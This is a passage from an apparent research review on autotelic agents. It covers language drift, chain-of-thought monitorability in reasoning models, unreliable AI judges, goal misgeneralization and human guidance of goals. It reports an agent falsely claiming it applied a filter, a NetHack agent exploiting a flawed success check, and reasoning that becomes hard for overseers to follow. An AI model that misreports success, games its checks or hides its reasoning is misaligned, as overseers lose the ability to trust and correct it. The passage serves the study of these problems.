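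To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers replaced the candidates with captions people had written for the picture. When only the component that chose the caption learned, people did slightly better than the trained partner, at 92% against 88%. When both agents' vision systems also learned, the partner reached 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The person had to guess, but the partner picked correctly, apparently because the pair had come to use the phrase for something more specific, such as a yellow hat. Checking the caption for grammar or truth would not have revealed such a shift in meaning.

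### Relearning the language in rounds

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) returned to the translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, using a method based on research into how languages pass between human generations. They copy the agent and briefly train the copy, called the teacher, on the task. The teacher then writes a set of example translations, and the original agent, called the student, briefly learns to imitate them. They repeat the process with the improved student. Because the imitation is brief, the student picks up regular patterns more easily than the teacher's odd habits.

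Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score near its starting level. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human examples into the training, much as in the bargaining experiment. Giving those examples more weight better preserved the English, but at the highest weight the German score was 3.6 points lower than with the new method.

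The new method still produced strange English for rare words. When the researchers stopped using it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. An agent meant to learn indefinitely would therefore have to keep using the method.

### Reasoning models

All these agents were small by current standards. Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers often reward only the answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero largely this way, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

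According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company addressed this in its next model, R1, by first training it on examples of reasoning, including some by R1-Zero that people had corrected, and then adding a reward for staying in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a smaller model, which mixed languages more and more during training without it. The reward kept language consistency steady and barely changed maths scores, but made coding slightly worse. Bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing isn't always drift.

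Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, while imitating a fixed body of examples does. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[*D*(*P* ∥ π)]

where *P* is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would give to a prompt. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model gives less probability to things people would write, and E averages over prompts.

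They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18, even if it writes flawless English. At 99.99% the minimum is about 3.01, and perfect accuracy would make the drift infinite. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model keeps people's mistaken reasoning but reaches the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow, even if they rarely think of it.

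Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate worked solutions. Other models read the beginning of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer the trained model would give. Reward training made the answers harder to guess than imitation did for Llama and Gemma, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so reward training mostly taught it to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn new behaviour. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also became harder for one another to follow, which suggests that each run changed in a different way.

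Results from three small models and one set of problems can't establish a general rule. If the pattern does hold more widely, autotelic agents are especially likely to show it, because many of them deliberately practise what they can't yet do. Another agent of the same design might not be able to interpret an agent's goals either.

### Mixed evidence from larger models

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found little sign of illegible reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning on difficult problems, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow. Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. The grader gave much lower scores to text the researchers had deliberately scrambled, so it could detect obvious failures. But it might miss a familiar word used with a new meaning, and because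 the scores are for finished models, they don't show whether legibility changed during training.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can become a better guide to its internal computation early in reward training, so more training doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor. The improvement depended on varied data and examples of following instructions, and better reasoning performance didn't guarantee it.

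Reasoning in ordinary English can still be hard to use if it skips steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had weaker models finish tasks from incomplete reasoning by stronger ones (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*). In 84,000 samples from 12 models, the reasoning of the best-performing and most efficient models was the least useful. This is worrying for oversight, which often relies on a weaker reader following a stronger system.

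Some reasoning from OpenAI's o3 is far stranger, including the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, some commenters argue that words' meanings shift by default when training rewards outcomes, and that other companies' models look readable because of extra training on their reasoning. Others think o3's training was unusually messy, since most other models write something close to ordinary English. One commenter cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to which 0.55% of the model's reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute without knowing how each company trained its models.

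### Frozen generators, trained generators and skill libraries

The risk for an agent that sets its own goals depends on which of its components learn. LMA3's goal generator stays frozen, so its sentences should stay grammatical, though it might copy odd phrases from the earlier goals in its prompt. If designers added a component that learned to choose among the generator's proposals, the meanings of words could also shift, as happened with "tree".

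LMA3 also keeps its success check frozen, so the reward depends on one fixed reading of the words. Lazaridou and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained speakers with a listener that didn't learn. For the speaker penalized for drifting from its original language, this raised people's success from 69% to 75%. The fixed reading can still be wrong, and then a readable label may misdescribe what the agent does.

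A generator that trains along with the policy resembles the pair of translators. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) comes closest to testing this setup, in a strategy game where an instructor writes orders and an executor carries them out. The paper reports how often an order to build one kind of unit led the executor to build another. The chance of a mismatch, summed over the different orders, was 2.98 after training on one task and 1.98 after training on several. Training on several tasks probably helps because a private meaning that suits one task may fail in another. This is encouraging for agents with many goals, but most of the mismatch remained.

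A growing library of named skills raises a different problem, because an agent can define new names using old ones. Suppose "prep" means washing and slicing a vegetable, "base" means prepping and frying an onion, and "dinner two" means making a base and adding rice. Each definition is readable, but someone who sees only "dinner two" can't tell that it involves hot oil. If every name combines two names from the level below, a name ten levels up stands for 1,024 basic actions. If a reader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding each definition, they will interpret a chain of ten correctly only about 60% of the time.

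Names can also change meaning without anyone editing their definitions. If the agent improves "prep" by adding a step with boiling water, "base" and "dinner two" also include that step. A person who approved "dinner two" last month has not approved the new version. Designers could let readers expand any name into basic actions, and require new approval for every skill that depends on a changed one. The expanded list might still be too long to read, so a veto on particular actions would remain useful.

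### Testing whether outsiders can predict behaviour

None of these experiments tracked whether an agent's self-chosen goals stayed readable over a long run, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. A suitable test would measure how well outsiders can predict behaviour from the text of a goal. Researchers would save copies of the agent at successive stages and randomly sample the goals it pursues at each one. For each goal, an outsider would see the text and the starting scene, then try to pick the resulting behaviour out of four recordings, three of which come from other goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

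A falling score could mean that the wording had become worse or that the behaviour had become harder to describe. To separate these, a person could watch each recording and write their own description for another group of readers. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Training episodes | Correct with the agent's wording | Correct with a person's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 92% |
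| 10,000 | 65% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 55% |

By 10,000 episodes, the agent's goal descriptions are a poor guide to its behaviour, although people can still describe that behaviour well. By 100,000 episodes, people struggle to describe it too, so fixing the agent's descriptions would restore only part of the lost readability.

The recordings should show successful attempts, because otherwise a clumsy agent would look like an unreadable one. Some of the wrong options should differ from the right one in ways that matter for safety, such as frying a potato instead of boiling it. A time limit would reveal goals that people can understand but that take too long to review. Researchers could also compare new readers with people who have followed the agent from the start. If only the experienced readers do well, people can still learn the agent's language, but an inspector who arrives late would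 need training before safely approving its goals.

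## Tests of whether a goal label matches what the agent does

A goal label can use words in their ordinary senses and still misdescribe what the agent does. Suppose a kitchen agent's list of skills includes "slice the yellow potato". The entry would look the same under any of three errors. In a wrong description, the relabeler wrote the label about an episode in which the agent only picked the potato up. In a false success, the reward function accepted a failed attempt. In a proxy goal, the agent learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. For example, it may have sliced the yellow potato every time but learned to slice whatever lies nearest the sink, because the potato always lay there.

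### How many marked successes are real

Colas and colleagues compared the verdicts of LMA3's language-model judge with human labels on 100 attempts. People labeled 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge wrongly rejected 9% of the successes and wrongly accepted 9% of the failures. Someone reading the agent's list of skills needs to know what share of the accepted attempts really succeeded. That share depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on these error rates.

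Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 of them succeed. The judge accepts 91 of those and 81 of the 900 failures, so only 91 of the 172 accepted attempts, or 53%, are real. If only 10 attempts succeed, the judge accepts about 9 of them and 89 failures, and the share falls to 9%. In general, if a fraction *p* of attempts succeeds, the share is

0.91*p* / (0.91*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*))

If 56% of attempts succeed, as in the human-labelled sample, 93% of marked successes would be real. An agent that keeps trying goals just beyond its abilities will succeed less often. The 9% error rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four of 44 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 21%. If 10% of attempts succeed, the share of marked successes that are real could therefore be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

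LMA3's memory also causes a problem because it keeps only the shortest command sequence for each goal. Suppose the agent knows a real way to slice the potato in four commands, and the judge then accepts a two-command attempt that only picks the potato up. The agent replaces the real sequence with the false one, and a later four-command success cannot reverse this because it is longer. If the judge's mistakes were independent, ten short failed attempts would give a 61% chance of at least one such replacement.

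### When false successes become subgoals

LMA3's generator builds each new goal from two to four goals that the agent has supposedly reached. Suppose a plan works only if every subgoal in it is real, and the judge then checks the plan with the same error rates as before. If 10% of the agent's first attempts succeed, the share of marked successes that are real changes as follows:

| Goals | Each built from two earlier goals | Each built from four earlier goals |
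|---|---|---|
| First goals | 53% | 53% |
| Built from the first goals | 80% | 46% |
| One level higher | 95% | 33% |
| Two levels higher | 99% | 10% |

With two subgoals, the chance that both are real is 0.53², or 28%. Plans therefore succeed more often than the first attempts did, and the judge has fewer failures to accept by mistake. With four subgoals, the chance is 0.53⁴, or 8%, which is lower than the success rate of the first attempts, so the errors grow at each level. Errors grow in this way when the first success rate is below about 13% for plans with four subgoals, about 6% for three, and about 1% for two.

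Small differences in the agent's early success rate can decide whether false successes build up. The problem is probably worse in the real kitchen, because each stored sequence started from a freshly reset kitchen, and even one that truly succeeded may fail when it follows another. The judge's mistakes may also be related. If it counts any potato on a chopping board as sliced, it could make the same mistake on every subgoal about slicing.

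### Agents that exploit their judges

Other judges have done worse than LMA3's. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges on 1,302 expert-labelled attempts by web-browsing agents. At least 30% of the attempts that each judge marked as successful had failed. The judges often accepted the agent's own account. For example, one agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were even worse at detecting harm along the way. Experts agreed with less than 8% of GPT-4o mini's warnings that an agent's unnecessary actions might have side effects. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

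Training an agent on a judge's scores can make the judge's mistakes more common, because the agent repeats whatever earns reward. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents with rewards from models that measured how closely the agent's behaviour matched a written instruction. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents were supposed to grab a key and leave the room, but they also earned reward for falling off cliffs. The models were largely insensitive to the order of events, so an agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it might earn a high reward for repairing it first. Across three games, agents trained this way scored 41% to 49% lower on average than an agent rewarded for finding new situations.

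Huang and colleagues also built an exact detector and deliberately added errors to it. Giving small undeserved rewards harmed learning more than withholding deserved ones, which favours strict judges. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model judging short videos accepted too many failures when it answered only yes or no. Requiring at least 80% confidence in "yes" greatly reduced these errors on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter version of LMA3's judge might accept only 70% of real successes but also only 3% of failures. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes would then rise from 53% to 72%.

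Agents trained on a model's verdicts don't always learn to exploit its errors. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on such verdicts also improved at the real task. Although the verdicts were consistently inaccurate, real performance never fell while the judged score kept rising, a result the researchers note is limited to their training budget.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. One of its tasks was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent earned a reward for finding the oracle and further rewards for events that a language model considered good play. It completed the task about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. Instead, it killed a particular monster and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then stayed near another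 monster without attacking until that monster appeared to be the oracle. The game's success check depended only on how the monster appeared, so it counted the task as complete.

An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick. The language model's rewards encouraged sensible play on their own, but combined with the task reward, they taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit the flawed check. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the language model's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the oracle. An autotelic agent that combines a learning-progress score with a success check could fail in the same way, and testing each reward separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

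Agreement between a label and the agent's reward is weak evidence that the label is right. Training selects behaviour that the reward function accepts, so the two will tend to agree even if the reward function is wrong. In LMA3, one version of ChatGPT writes the labels, checks them and rewards the agent. Colas and colleagues also used it to measure how well the agent had mastered its goals, so a high score could partly reflect the judge's mistakes. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, approval from both would raise the share of real successes from 53% to 92%, whereas a second judge that made the same mistakes would leave it at 53%. The survival rule in Habitats has a similar limit, because it shows which policy scores best on a reward program but not whether the program rewards what its name suggests.

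### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

An agent can learn a proxy goal even if every reward it receives is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new setting but did not pursue the intended goal. By contrast, if someone moved the potato in LMA3's kitchen, the agent's memorised commands might fail, which would be a failure of capability.

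Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but that much variety isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the mouse could learn to seek a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of training mazes.

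They also prove that rare exceptions may not help. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops once the mouse's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, the mouse may still be going to the corner instead of the cheese.

The proposed remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and what the agent earns there. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them. The corner-seeking mouse has low average regret but very high regret in the rare mazes that expose its mistake, so the program finds those mazes and repeats them. When 1% of mazes had cheese away from the corner, every version of this method taught the mouse to find it, while ordinary training did not. The method did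 less well in a harder game with keys and chests, where one version estimated the best possible reward so poorly that it fell behind ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual settings, where a language-model judge may be least reliable.

An agent that never stops learning can create such unusual settings itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed an agent in a small world where it earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement earned more reward, so chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible looked like the same goal. Once skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one fell, the loss was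 permanent.

A goal label can stop matching what an agent does as the agent becomes more skilled. This is a particular risk for autotelic agents, because they are meant to keep improving. A label such as "gather wood" might match the agent's behaviour in every test until the agent becomes skilled enough to clear the forest. Evaluators would have to repeat the test as the agent's skills grow.

### Looking inside a language-model agent

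The researchers in these experiments could only infer a goal from behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined the model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. The model always saw the whole map, so its mistakes couldn't come from having to remember or explore hidden areas.

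The researchers compared each move with the shortest route. Accuracy fell as the mazes became larger and denser, but this could be because the model lacked skill or because it pursued something else. They also reflected or rotated the mazes, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. This is evidence that the model wasn't following a simple proxy, such as always heading for one corner, though the tests could have missed a small bias.

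Adding a key revealed that the model was biased towards collecting keys. When it needed the key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" is still a good description of what the model was doing, but it omits the key's influence on the route.

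The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what each square of the maze contained and was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. A simpler probe did much worse, which suggests that the model stores the map in a complicated form.

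The reconstructed map helps show whether a model that moves away from the goal square has a different goal or is wrong about where the square is. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze. But only four moves are possible, so some of these matches would occur by chance. The real map also explained the model's moves slightly better overall, at about 87% compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed map.

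Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. Its first-move predictions were correct 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model's activity therefore contained at least a rough plan, although the probe could not recover most longer plans.

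These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from an altered maze. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity at every layer at once. A probe that finds the goal square also doesn't show that the model is trying to get there, because the prompt marks the square.

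Langosco and colleagues examined two parts of their coin-collecting agent. The part that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the end wall. But whenever the researchers made that wall passable, the policy, which chooses the moves, sent the agent straight through it. Someone who inspected only the estimates would have attributed the wrong goal to the agent.

Probes would be harder to use on an agent that invents its goals. In the maze, the researchers knew where everything was, so they could train the probes on correct answers. With an agent that invents its goals, an inspector might have to train probes on the relabeler's descriptions instead, and the probes could learn the relabeler's mistakes.

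### What each check can catch

| Check | Wrong description | False success | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | Yes, if the person sees the attempt itself | Yes, if the person sees the attempt itself | Only if the setting separates the two goals |
| Altered settings | Only with a reliable verdict on each attempt | Only with a reliable verdict on each attempt | Yes, if the change separates the two goals |
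| Second judge | Yes, if it makes different mistakes | Yes, if it makes different mistakes | Only if the setting separates the two goals |
| Executable success condition | Yes, if the condition matches the label | Yes, if the condition is correct | Only if the setting separates the two goals |
| Probing internal states | No, unless combined with a check on behaviour | No | Possibly, as support for a behavioural test |

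Human audits find more false successes when people sample from the attempts that the judge accepted. If 1% of attempts succeed and the judge has LMA3's error rates, 100 random attempts would include only about ten accepted ones, whereas 100 accepted attempts would include about 91 false successes. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Lù and colleagues' study, a second expert labelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

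Executable conditions were the most precise check in that study. About 84% of the attempts they accepted were real successes, but they accepted only 56% of all successes. One condition rejected a correct answer because the answer gave the name of a national park in a full sentence. Rejecting real successes is the safer mistake when the agent will build on its successes, but it also leaves skills off the list that people read. An open-ended agent would need a new condition for every goal, and a language model that misunderstands a goal may make the same mistake in the code. The hallucinating agent passed NetHack's success check even though that check was also executable.

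Testing an agent in an altered setting is the most direct way to find a proxy goal, but it depends on the judge recognising success in the new setting. Suppose the goal is labelled "slice the yellow potato", and an inspector moves that potato and puts a red one near the sink. An agent that has learned to slice whatever is near the sink will slice the red potato, and it will pass if the judge accepts any sliced potato. A person should therefore check the judge's verdicts in the altered setting before relying on the result.

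## Experiments in which people guide the choice of goals

People can check what an agent has learned, but they can also influence what it tries to learn next. How much work this takes depends partly on who acts first. In the text kitchen, it could happen in four ways:

- A person suggests a goal, such as "make soup", and the agent adds it to its list (goal injection).
- The agent asks for a goal or a demonstration when it stops making progress alone.
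- The agent acts, and a person then judges the results, for instance by saying which of two kitchens is closer to having soup ready.
- The person and the agent share a curriculum, in which the person sets some of the goals and the agent picks the rest.

### Mixing suggested goals with the agent's own

An agent with a shared curriculum needs a rule for how often to follow suggestions. Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Explore*, used a simple one. In a fraction *s* of episodes, a tutor chooses the goals. In the rest, the agent spends a fraction *r* of its time on earlier suggestions that it failed to reach, and otherwise picks at random from the goals it has discovered. The chance that it pursues goal *g* is then

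*P*(*g*) = *s* × *T*(*g*) + (1 − *s*) × [*r* × *F*(*g*) + (1 − *r*) × *O*(*g*)]

Here *T*(*g*) is the chance that the tutor proposes *g*, *F*(*g*) is the chance of drawing it from the failed suggestions, and *O*(*g*) is the chance of drawing it from the agent's own discoveries. In the experiments, *r* is 0.5. If the tutor is present for 20% of episodes, the agent spends 40% rehearsing failed suggestions and 40% on its own discoveries. If the tutor is present for only 0.2%, the agent still spends 49.9% on rehearsal as long as failed suggestions remain, so a tutor who is rarely present can influence about half of what the agent does.

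The agent used a simulated robot arm to move five blocks. Its goals were arrangements of the blocks, defined by which ones were close together and which sat on top of others. About 70,000 arrangements were physically possible. The tutor was a program with a map of which arrangements were one move apart and a list of those the agent had already reached. It first suggested an arrangement from the list that was one move away from a new one. If the agent succeeded, the tutor suggested the new one.

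Without a tutor, the agent never discovered towers of four or five blocks. The tutor's suggestions made a significant difference when given in 0.1% of episodes, and 0.2% was enough for the agent to master every kind of arrangement tested. Agents that followed suggestions in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than agents that only followed suggestions. Choosing goals by learning progress didn't replace the tutor, because it directed the agent only towards goals it had already discovered.

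Akakzia and colleagues also removed the rehearsal. Without it, the agent with a tutor in 20% of episodes still succeeded, though more slowly, but the agent with a tutor in 0.2% of episodes performed poorly. Rare suggestions had worked because the agent stored them and kept practising them.

### A teacher with a fishing rod

A person can also give an agent a goal by demonstrating it. In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018), a simulated robot arm learned to land a fishing float at any chosen spot on the water. One of the two researchers recorded 127 demonstrations, moving a physical arm by hand to control the simulated rod.

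The robot made 5,000 movements and saw a demonstration after every 30. After each demonstration, it briefly imitated the movement with small variations and treated the spot where the float had landed as a possible goal. It then went back to choosing spots in areas where its skill was changing fastest. By the end, its average error was half that of a robot that moved at random, and it also did better than robots that only imitated or only explored alone.

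The demonstrations changed the robot's goals as well as its accuracy. In one version, the researchers let it choose goals from an area 10,000 times larger than the area the float could reach. The robot without a teacher scattered its goals across the whole area, while the one with a teacher kept them near the reachable water. The teacher had spread the demonstrations evenly and wasn't trying to make the robot prefer any part of that water. The experiment therefore shows that a person can steer a robot away from impossible goals, but it doesn't test whether the same method works for goals the robot can reach.

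Nguyen and Oudeyer also found that the human teacher's demonstrations helped the learner slightly more than demonstrations of the most reliable movements of robots that had already learned the task, even though the learner couldn't copy the human exactly. The person's movements all had a similar shape, which probably made them easier to generalise. The study had only one human teacher, so it is hard to know whether others would have done as well.

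### Letting the agent decide when to ask

In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (2018), Nguyen and Oudeyer let a simulated robot decide for itself when to ask for a demonstration and which teacher to ask. It could mimic the teacher's movement, or it could emulate the teacher, which means adopting the same outcome as a goal and finding its own way there. The robot scored each option by its recent progress with that option, divided by a cost. Practising alone cost 1 and using a teacher cost 2. In most episodes, it subtracted the lowest score from all the others and chose in proportion to what was left. Here is an example with invented progress figures and only three options:

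| Option | Recent progress | Cost | Score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Ask teacher A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Ask teacher B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0% |

Teacher A helped most, but the robot still practised alone more often because asking was penalised more heavily. It also chose at random in 5% of episodes, so that it would occasionally try teacher B again.

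The robot had to learn to throw a ball to different distances and heights and to place it at different angles. Its three teachers were stored sets of demonstrations. One was skilled at throwing and two at placing, but the robot misread the movements of one of the placing teachers. It learned to seldom ask the throwing teacher about placing, and to aim for the results shown by the teacher it misread without copying the movements. Across both tasks, it made smaller errors than robots limited to a single strategy. It also asked for help less as it gained skill.

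That saves teachers' time, but the score doesn't measure danger. A kitchen agent that was quickly learning on its own to heat oil would be unlikely to ask anyone about it. Designers could reduce the penalty for asking about goals that involve the stove, but they would have to identify those goals in advance.

### Asking people which result is closer

Judging a result usually takes less skill than demonstrating one. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) showed people two situations that a robot had reached and asked which was closer to a given goal. They trained a model on the answers to estimate the distance *f* between any situation and the goal. The robot then picked a situation to return to, with probability proportional to exp(−α*f*), and tried random actions from there.

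The number α sets how strongly the estimates influence the robot's choice. Suppose the robot can return to either of two situations, with estimated distances of 1 and 3. If α is 0, it picks each half the time. If α is 1, it picks the nearer one 88% of the time, and if α is 3, 99.8% of the time. A high α speeds up exploration when the estimates are good, but makes it harder to recover when they are wrong.

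In one experiment, 109 people in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a robot in a simulated kitchen. They took less than two minutes on average to make 30 comparisons, so the whole experiment used at most about three hours of human judgement. The robot learned better from these people than from answers generated by a program. Starting from five demonstrations each, physical robots learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 comparisons over 6 hours.

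When Torne and colleagues added errors to simulated answers, the robot took longer but still learned the task. The comparisons affect only where it explores, and it learns how to reach places through hindsight relabelling, which doesn't use them. This protects the robot from careless or malicious answers but also limits what people can do with honest ones. They can't use comparisons to replace the goal, which the robot receives in advance. If they keep marking one place as far from the goal, the robot will visit it less often, but they can't prevent it from learning how to get there from any visit it makes.

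### Selecting results and defining what counts as different

People have more control when their choices decide which results survive, as they did on the picture-breeding website Picbreeder and in Woolley and Stanley's 2014 experiment, which added human selection to a search for novelty. A person can also guide a search by saying which results are alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, start from three results and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. Their method places each result at a point *z* in a space where similar results should lie close together. If the answer is the second, training reduces the loss

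max(0, *m* + *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂) − *D*(*z*₁, *z*₃))

where *D* is the distance between two points and *m* is a required margin. Suppose *m* is 1. If the similar pair is 2 apart and the other pair is 2.5 apart, the loss is 0.5, so training adjusts the points. If the distances are 1 and 3, the loss is zero. The method then divides this space into the niches that MAP-Elites fills. It keeps collecting answers as the search goes on, because judgements about early, poor results may not suit later ones.

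On a robot-arm task, the method scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and variety of everything it found. A search that used the true measure of variety scored 74.8, and the best method without feedback scored 53.0. But a formula calculated the "human" answers from the arm's true position. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and also reports that it produced more variety, by people's standards, than methods that learn from the data alone.

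Ding and colleagues also applied their method to an image generator. Answers from a model trained on human similarity judgements guided the search, and 50 people evaluated only the finished images. They preferred the new method's images in 58% of cases and the ordinary generator's in 32%, and found the new method's more varied in 67%.

Judgements of similarity could also hide a danger. Someone might see a pan of hot water and a pan of hot oil as nearly the same. If the algorithm put both in the same niche, it would keep only the one that scored higher, and a person reviewing the results might never learn that the other was possible.

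### The programme for teachable agents

Sigaud and colleagues want to combine these forms of guidance in one agent that ordinary people can teach much as they teach children. They base the design on guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. From research on how adults tutor children, they drew up a checklist for agents and their tutors and compared existing systems against it. Besides IMAGINE, those systems include DECSTR, a block-stacking agent that turns descriptions into goals, and its successor GANGSTR, which Akakzia and colleagues trained with their tutor.

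| Part of the design | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with its tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sets its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It learns from language | Partly | Partly | No |
| It breaks goals into subgoals | No | No | Yes |
| It practises the tutor's goals alone | No | No | Yes |
| The tutor keeps track of what it can do | No | No | Yes |
| It recognises when someone is trying to teach it | No | No | No |
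| It learns by watching others | No | No | No |
| It asks questions or reports what it has understood | No | No | No |

No agent in the table combines all the parts that researchers have built separately. GANGSTR, for example, receives suggestions in a code it was built to interpret, so a person couldn't guide it by typing "build a tower".

Sigaud and colleagues also note that GANGSTR pursues a suggestion as soon as it gets one. They want future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own, with some agents more teachable than others, as some children are. This would make the agents more realistic, but it would also let them reject suggestions. GANGSTR's readiness to follow its tutor is therefore weak evidence about how these future agents would respond to people.

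### What the guidance changed

| Experiment | Source of the guidance | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Akakzia and colleagues) | A program | Goals practised, speed and range of skills |
| Fishing (Nguyen and Oudeyer) | One of the researchers | Goals chosen and accuracy |
| Throwing and placing (Nguyen and Oudeyer) | Stored demonstrations from simulated teachers | Choice of teacher and accuracy |
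| Kitchen and physical robots (Torne and colleagues) | Real people | Places explored and speed, but not the final goal |
| Robot arm and maze (Ding and colleagues) | A formula | Variety of results |
| Images (Ding and colleagues) | A model trained on human judgements | Variety of images |

Simulated teachers make experiments easier to run and repeat, but they can be better or worse than people. The block-stacking tutor never tired and tracked every arrangement the agent had reached, which no person could do. In the kitchen, the program's answers were less useful than those of real people, perhaps because it relied on a simple formula for distance. Models may be closer substitutes for people in some tasks. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) found that a model's ratings of creative texts correlated with human ratings. Despite such a correlation, a model can consistently misjudge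 one kind of text, and a search that rewards high ratings might find that kind.

None of these experiments measured safety, such as whether a guided agent caused less damage or gave up a goal that someone objected to. Colas and colleagues expect agents that develop in contact with people to pick up human norms and values, but stacking blocks and landing floats give an agent almost no opportunity to do so.

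Language-model agents can take suggestions in ordinary sentences. Even a casual remark may act as a suggestion, as the operator's comment about being mortal did in Szeider's experiment. The effect may not last unless the agent saves the remark in its notes. It is unclear whether anyone has compared language-model agents that receive goals from real users with similar agents that set goals without user input.

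### Why guidance can fail or fade

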